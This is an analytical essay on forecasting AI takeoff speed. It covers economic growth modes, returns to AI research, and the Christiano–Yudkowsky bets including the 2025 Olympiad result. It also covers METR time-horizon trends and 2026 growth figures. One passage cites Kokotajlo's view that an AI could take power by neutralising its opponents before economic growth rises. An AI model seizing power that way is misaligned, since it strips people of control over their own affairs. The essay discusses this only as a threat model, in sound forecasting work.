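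The loop failed because more technology stopped leading to more children. AI might restore it in another form. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that standard economic models typically predict explosive growth once machines can do the work of people, because an economy can use its output to build more machines. Developers can add AI researchers without waiting for the population to grow, but they need chips, time for experiments and permission to continue. A shortage of any of these could stop the acceleration after one doubling or after twenty.

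### Extending the series of past accelerations

Robin Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fits a different curve to a similar history, modelling two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and growth in each period was about a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a fourth period will begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

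Hanson put the doubling time of the industrial economy at 15 years, and a hundredth of that is about 55 days. Growth by a factor of a few hundred takes about eight doublings, or some 120 years at 15 years each. He thought the industrial mode had already lasted about a century, so on this pattern it was nearing its end. He was more cautious about the speed in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an announcement of the work from the same year. There he suggested a doubling time between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years.

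This method reverses premise 3. Hanson extrapolates a series of breaks, so smooth growth at the present rate would depart from his trend. But his three growth modes give only two transitions, and the records of the earlier one are poor. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the history could show either a new kind of growth at each stage or one continuous acceleration. The continuous version resembles von Foerster's hyperbola, which has already failed as a forecast of population.

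Hanson's series doesn't show what will cause the next mode, and he doubted that a small AI project could start one alone. In a 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he observed that tools often help to improve one another, sometimes in rapid bursts. He added that these bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

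Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never pulled far ahead of everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how quickly a project's output becomes its own input, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. AI that does the research itself would feed its output back into its own improvement much more directly than Engelbart's tools did. His case still shows that feedback alone is weak evidence of an explosion, because most feedback doesn't lead to one.

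### Extending a level or extending a mechanism

Tadepalli's two growth rates can produce several different forecasts. A forecaster who extends the level of software efficiency, at 2.5-fold a year, expects it to rise about 100-fold in five years. For one who extends the mechanism behind that growth, the result depends on who does the research. If laboratories stopped hiring and AI gave no help, diminishing returns would limit the gain to about sixfold, taking r as 1.07 and λ as 1. If AI took over the research completely, as in the earlier illustration, the gain would be about 240-fold and the growth rate would still be rising.

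Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. It assumes that forecasters should expect the straight line to continue, but the line may be a by-product of a workforce that grew at a steady rate. A forecaster who predicts a bend can still be relying on the mechanism that produced the trend. If r is above 1 and AI is about to do most of the research, the burden of explanation falls on forecasters who expect the same exponential to continue.

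However, a forecaster has to apply the same mechanism to the whole forecast. They can't extrapolate a straight line to the date when AI automates research and switch to a bent one afterwards, unless AI contributes very little until then. If AI is already speeding up research, the trend has already begun to bend and the forecast date should be earlier. If returns are below 1, the later acceleration won't last.

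This mechanism does not necessarily produce a sudden jump. With r at 1.07, the growth rate in the illustration would be only 43 percent higher after five years, which few people would call a jump. To predict one, a forecaster needs returns well above Tadepalli's central estimate, or reason to think that the switch from human to AI researchers would itself multiply research effort many times over.

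## Whether a smooth record counts against a later jump

Many people take years of smooth progress as evidence that progress will stay smooth, whatever a model of AI research implies. The strength of that evidence depends on which other kinds of progress would have produced the same record.

### Three hypotheses and one record

Suppose a forecaster is considering three hypotheses about AI:

- *Smooth throughout*: progress follows a steady trend all the way to superintelligence.
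- *Smooth until a threshold*: progress follows the same trend up to some level of ability and then leaps.
- *Frequent breaks*: progress leaps or stalls every few years.

The forecaster starts with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent for the three hypotheses. They think a record as smooth as the real one had a 90 percent chance of occurring if either of the first two is true, and a 30 percent chance if the third is true and breaks are frequent. These numbers are illustrative. The standard way to revise the starting probabilities is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each one by the chance of the evidence under that hypothesis and then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

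| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of a smooth record | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth throughout | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Smooth until a threshold | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Frequent breaks | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The smooth record cuts the probability of frequent breaks by more than half. The threshold hypothesis becomes slightly more probable, but it remains exactly three fifths as probable as smooth progress throughout, because the forecaster would expect the same record under either hypothesis. More smooth years wouldn't change that ratio, and they could only raise the probability of the threshold hypothesis towards 37.5 percent.

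The overall chance of a break hardly changes either. Suppose that AI will reach the threshold, if there is one, in the next period of the same length. Someone who had never seen the record would put the chance of a break in that period at 49 percent, compared with 46 percent for someone who had seen it.

A smooth record does count against thresholds that AI has already passed. Suppose the forecaster had thought the threshold equally likely to be at a time horizon of an hour, a day, a week, a month or a year, and AI then passed an hour and a day without a jump. Only three of the five possible thresholds remain, so the chance of a smooth record on the threshold hypothesis falls to three fifths of 0.9, or 0.54, and the probability of the hypothesis ends up at 24 percent instead of 35. People who expected a jump at a level that AI has since passed should therefore become less confident, and can't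 just move the threshold higher and stay as confident as before.

### A break for no stated reason

The calculation gives no reason to start the threshold hypothesis at 30 percent, and without independent support the hypothesis should start much lower. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in the 1950s with an invented colour word, *grue*. A thing is grue if someone examines it before, say, 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore seem to support predicting both that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be green and that they will be blue.

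"AI progress will be smooth until March 2029 and then leap" has the same form. It fits the record, but so do a leap in April 2029, a leap in 2040 and a collapse in March 2029. A forecaster with no reason to prefer one of these would have to spread probability over countless dates, sizes and directions, so each would get little. Fermi's prediction also had this form, since he expected his reactor to behave one way up to layer 56 and another way after it. He could single out that layer because he had measurements and a theory of what would change there.

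Goodman also showed that what counts as "no change" depends on vocabulary. *Bleen*, the reverse of grue, means blue if examined before 2030 and otherwise green. To someone who grew up with these two words, green would seem to be the colour that changes, because it means grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms people have long used in successful predictions, which favours green over grue.

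AI forecasters face a practical version of this problem when they choose a scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If horizons grew at a constant rate through both ranges, AI's progress in handling difficulty must have sped up. METR's scale has no long record of successful predictions to show whether forecasters should extend the constant growth in horizons or the accelerating progress in difficulty.

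### How often other technologies have jumped

Another way to choose a starting probability is to look at other technologies. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, and studied 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. The researchers measured the size of each discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate, and judged which ones were robust, meaning clear breaks from an established trend.

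| | At least 10 years of progress | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 2 |

AI Impacts reports that ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust discontinuities in its study. Nuclear weapons, for instance, increased the energy an explosive releases for its weight by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The study's two AI trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy at recognising images, including the 2012 result of AlexNet, the neural network that set off the boom in deep learning. Neither trend contained a jump of even ten years' progress, but the researchers had only two earlier years of image-recognition results to compare AlexNet with.

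The researchers treat 12 trends out of 38, or 32 percent, as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary trend will jump, because they looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But they studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

Turning the figures into a forecast for AI is harder still, because the answer depends on whether discontinuities are counted per year or per data point. The trends averaged 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which gives about a 1 percent chance per decade. But 1.4 percent of new data points were discontinuities of this kind, and at that rate a series of 15 record-setting AI models would have a 19 percent chance of containing one. The answers differ so much because AI developers set records far more often than cathedral builders did. Neither figure helps much in estimating the chance of a jump worth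 a year or two of progress, which would be enough to upset an AI forecast.

Discontinuities were also more common in some types of measure than in others. Of the 16 trends in a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, 13 had a discontinuity of at least ten years. Only two of the six trends in measures closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, had one. This supports Christiano's view that progress is steadier on measures people are paying to improve, though six trends is a very small sample.

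The study also offers some evidence on whether jumps come from thresholds or from trends that break often. Of the 12 trends that had a large, robust discontinuity, only two had another. If some trends were prone to breaking, more of them should have broken twice. That pattern does appear when smaller and less certain jumps are included, as 14 of the 20 trends with any substantial discontinuity had more than one.

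At least one of the large jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic raised the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean to 106 knots, 351 years ahead of the earlier trend. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years but couldn't fly far enough. Someone tracking their range would have seen the jump coming, but not someone tracking only the speed of ships. A smooth record in one technology is very weak evidence about how a different one will perform once it becomes usable.

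### Bets before the end

In late 2021 Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to say what his view implied about the years *before* any takeoff. Yudkowsky had argued that gradualists were repeatedly surprised by events such as the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, over a Go champion. Christiano denied that such events surprised him much. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and to let Yudkowsky choose the questions.

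Christiano suggested a format. Yudkowsky would name an event to which he gave a 20 percent chance and Christiano only 5 percent, and they would collect five of these. If none of the five happened, the result would favour Christiano by

(0.95 / 0.80)⁵ ≈ 2.4

to one. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. Even a small batch of such questions could therefore have shifted an undecided observer noticeably in either direction, long before anyone built a superintelligence.

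Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano mostly didn't disagree about the near future. He described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. He admitted that both of them were liable to forecast the next few years by "extrapolating straight lines while those are available." Unlike Christiano, he thought any given line might hold or break, and he usually couldn't say which. He also thought Christiano should have announced his expectations about systems like GPT-3 beforehand, instead of reporting afterwards that they hadn't surprised him.

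This defence works for the threshold hypothesis, which gives the same near-term forecasts as smooth progress, so people who hold it can't lose near-term bets to gradualists. But Christiano pointed out that if Yudkowsky makes the same predictions as a gradualist until the end, he can't look back after five years and say that events supported his view. He can cite AlphaGo as a success only if his view also implies frequent breaks, and then he should be willing to bet on more of them. Likewise, a run of smooth years gives Christiano no advantage over someone who expects a late threshold.

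AlphaGo was a better example for Yudkowsky than Christiano first allowed. During their discussions, Christiano estimated that computer Go had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating system for players. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. After some adjustments, he settled on about ten, which would count as a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Christiano thought this happened because hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind, which left a lot of easy progress to make. He expected far fewer jumps in an industry where many companies were already spending heavily.

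They had even more trouble finding bets about the end of the world. In the comments on Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. They would have had to agree on some arbitrary sign that the end was close and settle the bet when it appeared.

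### The Olympiad bet

Their bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was their only disagreement that would be settled by a known date. The IMO is an annual contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days, and about 8 percent of contestants win gold. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at 16 percent or more because he sensed that automated theorem-proving had a lot of untapped potential.

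Christiano started much lower, giving a gold medal in 2024 about a 1 percent chance and one by the end of 2025 less than 4 percent. He then looked up old problems and medal thresholds, found that some years were easier than he remembered, and raised his estimate for gold by the end of 2025 to 8 percent. He kept 4 percent for the harder feat of solving the year's most difficult problem. The forecasting site Metaculus also put gold by 2025 at around 8 percent.

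Christiano described the stakes as one *bit* of credit, with no money involved. This meant that an AI gold medal would count two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, because he had given it a 16 percent chance and Christiano had given it 8 percent. If AI failed, the result would count only 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally would put two thirds of their trust in Yudkowsky after a gold, or about 52 percent in Christiano otherwise.

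Before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out his terms for conceding in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to be built before the contest, had to work within the limit of four and a half hours a day, and would get no credit for partial solutions. He added that public AI progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover might narrowly win gold in an easy year, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

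In July 2025, models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems perfectly, scoring 35 points out of 42. It worked in ordinary language within the time limit, and the contest's own coordinators graded its answers. A year earlier, DeepMind's specialised systems had scored 28 points, but they had taken two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into formal language. OpenAI's model also solved five problems in 2025, with three former medallists as graders. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Neither model solved the sixth problem, a combinatorics problem that was the hardest by his definition, so the feat he had given a 4 percent chance didn't happen that year.

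In 2022 he had written that losing the bet would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. The second update makes sense only if a gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. Combined with his overall estimate of 8 percent for a gold, that implies a chance of about 13 percent in such a world and 6 percent otherwise. He reasoned that a gold would suggest progress depended more on where people chose to put engineering effort and less on gradual scaling. He also considered the bet a poor test of trend extrapolation, or of whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem-proving had no trend to extrapolate and few people had been investing in it.

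How AI won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad further weakens the argument for a hard takeoff. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. On the American team coach's difficulty scale, where 50 counts as "brutal", those five were rated from 5 to 25, and the unsolved sixth was rated 50. DeepMind's 2024 system had solved a problem rated 40, and an earlier version of the 2025 model had solved one rated 30 in May. Epoch AI thinks the models had mainly become more reliable, since each wrote five proofs without logical gaps in a single attempt. Both models scored exactly the minimum for gold, so a slightly less reliable model would have missed it.

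The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* gives a reason to take the result more seriously. It argues that the methods matter more than the medal, because general-purpose language models wrote proofs that a computer couldn't check automatically. Traders on prediction markets had also thought gold unlikely that year. But the post quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who described the result as the latest step in a steady progression. The tests that AI could pass had gone from problems that take top students about 0.1 minutes to ones that take 1, 10 and then about 100 minutes.

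Wei predicted in 2021 that AI would score only 30 percent on MATH, a much easier benchmark, by July 2025. Yudkowsky deserves a little credit for being closer than Christiano about the pace of progress, though he too had put the chance of a gold medal well below 50 percent. The medal is weak evidence about takeoff.

### If a trend can leap, it can stall

The next break in a trend could also be a plateau, which would undermine a forecast of near-term transformative AI. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as they supported exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the time horizons of 15 leading models. A sigmoid looks exponential at first and begins to level off at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. Their best fit put that point in June 2025, eight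 months before the paper.

The fit depends heavily on the latest models because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 10 percent error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, while even a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon is only 18 seconds, so the early part of the trend has almost no influence on the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

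They also gave a reason to expect a plateau, so the break in their trend is not arbitrary. In their model, an AI's time horizon depends on the quality of the underlying language model multiplied by the benefit of training it to reason, and each factor follows its own S-curve. If three technologies multiply together and each at first doubles performance every year, performance grows eightfold a year until one technology levels off, then fourfold, then twofold, and then stops. Progress continues only if new breakthroughs replace the old ones. In the version they fitted, the inflection came in November 2024 for underlying models and in June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

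If a smooth trend consists of separate breakthroughs that happened to arrive at convenient times, the next one could be late and cause a plateau, but it could just as well be unusually large and cause a jump.

Replying in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander agrees that every exponential flattens eventually but points out that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when. Official forecasters kept predicting that solar power's growth was about to level off, but it continued at the same rate. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise long before they did. He ranks the curve from Ge and colleagues first among such mistakes, because the next model released was well above it.

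An estimate from early 2026 supports him. METR's figures for the leading models of mid-2025 were around two hours, so a curve that reached its halfway point in June 2025 would level off at about four hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end of that wide interval is above four hours. The model was also ahead of Cotra's January forecast, which extended the exponential trend to guess 24 hours for the end of the year.

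The version with two technologies needed a later test, since it didn't depart from METR's trend until the summer. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research were still improving quickly and were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially several months after the model predicted they would level off. Progress was less impressive on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. AI may still be improving at these tasks from a low level, so poor performance doesn't show that progress has stopped. But a forecaster whose prediction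 depends on AI choosing research directions can't assume that the trend in checkable tasks also holds for tasks that need judgement.

A slowdown can delay what a forecast predicts even without a plateau. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated early in 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold, and expected the pace to drop again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been increasing spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) very quickly, which they could do only while it was a small part of their budgets. At tenfold a year, a one-hour horizon reaches a working month in 2.2 years. If growth falls back to 3.3-fold after the first year, it takes 3.4 years.

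Alexander thinks that people who predict a plateau should either explain what will cause it or accept Lindy's Law as the default. AI had been improving rapidly for about seven years, since 2019, so the rule gives a 22 percent chance that the trend will end within two years (2 divided by 7 + 2). But the rule only estimates when the trend will end, and it could end in a leap as well as a plateau. People who predict a leap should therefore also have to explain what will cause it or accept the same default.

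His figure makes the rule look more reassuring than it is over a whole forecast. If the trend began seven years ago, the chance of a change within the 3.7 years of the earlier example is 35 percent. If it began with the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, the trend was only about two and a half years old in late 2026, and the chance is 60 percent. If half of all changes are slowdowns, the chance that progress slows before AI reaches month-long tasks is 17 percent with the earlier starting date and 30 percent with the later one. A forecaster can lower the chance of a slowdown by arguing that AI's help with research makes a speed-up more likely, but the forecast date then depends on that argument as well as on the trend.

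## The reverse charge: short timelines against a gradual takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, argued in 2021 that short timelines fit badly with a gradual takeoff. World output has also followed a smooth trend, growing about 3 percent a year for decades. If AI transforms the economy gradually, growth has to start rising years before AI reaches human level. So if human-level AI is coming soon, either growth should already be picking up, or it will pick up late and steeply.

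Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo worked out what this would require if human-level AI arrived in 2030. Output would double in 2029, after already doubling between 2025 and 2028. For that to happen, growth would probably already have to be accelerating when he wrote, and he saw no sign of that. So either human-level AI would come later than 2030, or takeoff would be faster than Christiano expected.

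### Longer timelines or a faster takeoff

By Kokotajlo's account, Cotra and Christiano mostly responded to this tension by lowering their odds of human-level AI within ten years. He mostly raised his odds of a fast takeoff, because he found the arguments about timelines more solid than the arguments about takeoff. Either response is consistent. If a short timeline and a slow takeoff can't both happen, their probabilities only have to satisfy

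P(short timeline) + P(slow takeoff) ≤ 100%

Someone who gives 60 percent to a short timeline and 70 percent to a slow takeoff breaks this rule unless they also give at least 30 percent to the two happening together.

Christiano's estimates are consistent with this. He told Kokotajlo that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at around 30 percent, which leaves about 70 percent for a slow one. He also didn't think the arguments for short timelines justified even a 20 percent chance within ten years. Kokotajlo had forgotten the 30 percent figure and said they disagreed much less than he had thought. His own estimate was about 70 percent for a fast takeoff in the everyday sense, and 85 percent by Christiano's definition. In April 2025, the community estimate on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) was between theirs, at 57 percent for a slow takeoff.

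Christiano also accepted much of the argument. If human-level AI arrived within ten years, he expected takeoff to be very fast, with a median of about a year. But he thought takeoff would very likely last more than two months. Yudkowsky had allowed for as little as an hour between mediocre and great self-improvement. So two people can agree that takeoff would be "fast" and still disagree about whether anyone would have time to react.

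Bensinger thought Yudkowsky would put the chance of a slow takeoff far below Christiano's 70 percent, because the definition requires so many conditions to hold. AI that can double the economy has to be possible before superintelligence, and it must not lead to superintelligence within four years. Researchers have to choose to build it, businesses have to use it across much of the economy, and regulators have to let them. Kokotajlo cited this list when he raised his estimate to 85 percent.

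Long lists of requirements can make almost anything look unlikely. If six independent requirements each have an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance that all six are met is 26 percent, but at 90 percent each it is 53 percent. The requirements on Bensinger's list also tend to be met together, since businesses will try hardest to use AI, and press regulators hardest to allow it, if it is very profitable. The list does show that Christiano's definition requires much more than gradual progress in AI.

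### Why an early takeoff might be steep

Kokotajlo also had a reason for expecting AI itself to improve abruptly if it arrived early. He thought that existing ideas might be enough for extremely powerful AI, given between one and a million times the computing power of 2021. If that was right, companies were missing an enormous opportunity, and a young industry could quickly increase its spending tenfold, and then tenfold again. AI as a whole would then be like Go before AlphaGo, with easy gains still available, whereas Christiano's case for smooth progress assumes that investors have already taken most of them.

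Tom Davidson's model gives a similar result. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* reports his median estimate that training human-level AI with 2020 methods would take 10³⁶ operations. If the estimate is lowered to 10³¹, which also makes human-level AI arrive sooner, the model gives about a 40 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 70 percent chance that it lasts less than three years.

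Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued instead that short timelines make a slow takeoff *more* likely. He reasons that a longer wait could create a *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. If AI research stalled for twenty years while chips kept getting cheaper, the first group to find the missing idea could immediately run it on a huge scale. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a sympathetic reconstruction of OpenAI's position, adds that coordinating a slowdown should be easier while only a handful of companies lead the field. A commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff.

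Kokotajlo and Altman disagree about whether the unused capacity is money that investors had not yet spent, as Kokotajlo worried, or chips that factories had not yet made, as Altman did. Kokotajlo's worry has weakened since 2021. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates, the cost of a leading training run grows about 500-fold in five years, and its computing power about 3,000-fold. AI is no longer a neglected field, and each further tenfold increase is harder to pay for. But Altman's argument is about how smoothly AI improves, so even if he is right, an early takeoff could still be too quick to show up in world output first.

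### Whether growth has to come first

Kokotajlo thought it was a mistake to focus on world output. In his view, the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, is what matters, and it could easily come before growth accelerates. An AI could take power just by neutralising its opponents, but to raise world output it would have to spread through every industry.

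Kokotajlo compared this with European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the comparison, and the conquests took two centuries. The example shows only that a large shift of power can come before a large rise in growth.

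Christiano wasn't persuaded. He told Kokotajlo that AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each version and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one arrived.

Yudkowsky expects no such warning. In his discussion with Christiano, he predicted that world output would "stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly", because output tends to return to trend after a disturbance. He said that an AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but that design time is no longer what delays vaccines. He therefore extrapolates a smooth trend in output right up to the jump. Ordinary growth is expected under both his view and a long timeline, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

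### Gradualists after 2021

Later writers who doubt that AI will improve abruptly have dealt with the tension in different ways. Ege Erdil accepts longer timelines. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and about a 30 percent chance that it will happen within ten. He objected that people with very short timelines extrapolate from a vague sense of how impressive AI is, even though nobody knows how impressive it must become to do most jobs.

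Erdil preferred to extrapolate revenue. He valued the world's remote work at about $20 trillion a year, and used sales by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to measure the industry's growth. Companies spent about $100 billion on its chips in 2024. Spending would have to grow 200-fold to reach $20 trillion, which is about 7.6 doublings, or seven to eight years at one doubling a year. Erdil expected growth to slow before then, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew only about a tenth as fast. A commenter objected that Nvidia's sales measure what companies put into AI rather than what they get out of it.

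Extrapolating revenue has an advantage because revenue reflects both AI's ability and its economic effect. A forecaster who extrapolates test scores to an early date and world output to a gradual takeoff is using two trends that can't both continue. Erdil gets both an arrival date and a gradual economic effect from the revenue trend, but this works only if he is right that AI can't reach human level without first earning substantial revenue. A laboratory could instead build human-level AI before it had sold much.

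That is why his doubts about a software-only explosion matter. He thinks automating AI research will be about as hard as automating remote work in general, because real research is messy and involves far more than writing code. He also expects shortages of data and of computing power for experiments to hold AI researchers back. He gave about a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next decade, software progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months without the stock of chips more than doubling. He admitted that his arguments weren't very strong, and that if they failed, such an explosion would be about as likely as not. He does expect explosive growth eventually, after AI has automated much of the economy and can help build more chips and factories.

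The philosopher William MacAskill accepts a faster takeoff but expects a less extreme one than many others do. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates. He calls this a "more muted" explosion, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger one, and objected when Bensinger described him as expecting little acceleration. If time horizons double every six months, three to five years of progress is six to ten doublings, so an AI that could do a month of work at the start of that year could do between five and 85 years of work by the end.

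A rise of that size would be gradual only in the sense that it came through many improvements, and it wouldn't give the economy four years to double. MacAskill can therefore hold this view alongside a short timeline, as long as he doesn't also expect a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Like Altman, he leans towards thinking an earlier explosion would be spread over a longer time, because a shortage of chips would limit how far software could progress by itself.

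METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That is far below the tenfold speed-up that Erdil considered unlikely. But AI had not yet taken over all of Anthropic's research, so if the estimate is right, MacAskill's threefold to fivefold speed-up looks like a modest extension of the current one. The estimate also supports Christiano's expectation that research would visibly accelerate before AI could do all of it.

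### The same date with different takeoffs

Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that short timelines have become so common that they now hide most of the disagreement. She asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work that scientists and engineers do to develop physical technologies such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. People who accept that date can still disagree about how many years of progress at the old human pace would then happen in each calendar year.

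On the fast view, AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, then advances by centuries in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work it depends on, such as making chips, before progress becomes explosive. Physical technology would start to speed up before 2028, and the world would become unrecognisable over several years. Many people who worry less about AI expect no takeoff. They think automated research might keep economic growth in the richest countries at 2 percent a year, or raise it by half a percentage point.

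Cotra notes that people with the very shortest timelines often use "human-level AI" to mean something milder. This makes their takeoffs look longer, because they count from an earlier point. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't apply to someone who expects such AI in 2027 and a transformed economy in 2040, since the gap leaves plenty of time for output to double. But their short timeline is then for a less important milestone. When Cotra holds the milestone fixed, she agrees with Kokotajlo about the direction of the link, and says that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably expect automated science later too.

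She also points out that even on the fast view, a graph of AI's own abilities would rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. The break would appear in the graph of physical technology. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, goes further. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, his series of short posts, he lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among widely used concepts that he thinks do more harm than good because they are so unclear.

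### Uneven abilities

In 2025 a note by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, started a discussion about whether the old debate still made sense. One commenter argued that the debate had been too simple because it assumed AI would become generally intelligent and then superintelligent, with takeoff in between. Instead, developers had built systems that were better than most people at some things and much worse at others, and that were already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The commenter concluded that takeoff had begun, under conditions nobody had modelled.

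Another commenter answered that Christiano's prediction was mostly about society, so it could still be tested. Christiano expected AI that would produce something like 50 percent growth to arrive before AI powerful enough for 100 percent growth, probably years earlier. The commenter said that no such growth had happened, so if takeoff had already begun, or if human-level AI was only a few years away, Christiano would call this takeoff fast.

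Uneven abilities help explain how both commenters could be right. An AI that writes excellent code but can't manage a warehouse may speed up AI research long before it speeds up the economy, because AI companies mostly need the skills it has. The further AI's research skills get ahead of its other skills, the more likely a fast takeoff becomes by Christiano's definition, even if each skill improves gradually.

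### What growth shows in 2026

World output is growing at its usual pace. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) put growth in 2024 at 3.3 percent. Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports 3.5 percent for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1 percent for 2026. The OECD expects 3.2 percent in 2026 and 3.3 percent in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

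On Kokotajlo's schedule for human-level AI in 2030, output should double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. With growth of 3.5 percent in 2025 and 3.2 percent in 2026, output would have to grow by about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Even a four-year doubling that began in January 2027, at 19 percent a year, would end in December 2030, too late to come before a one-year doubling in 2029 or 2030.

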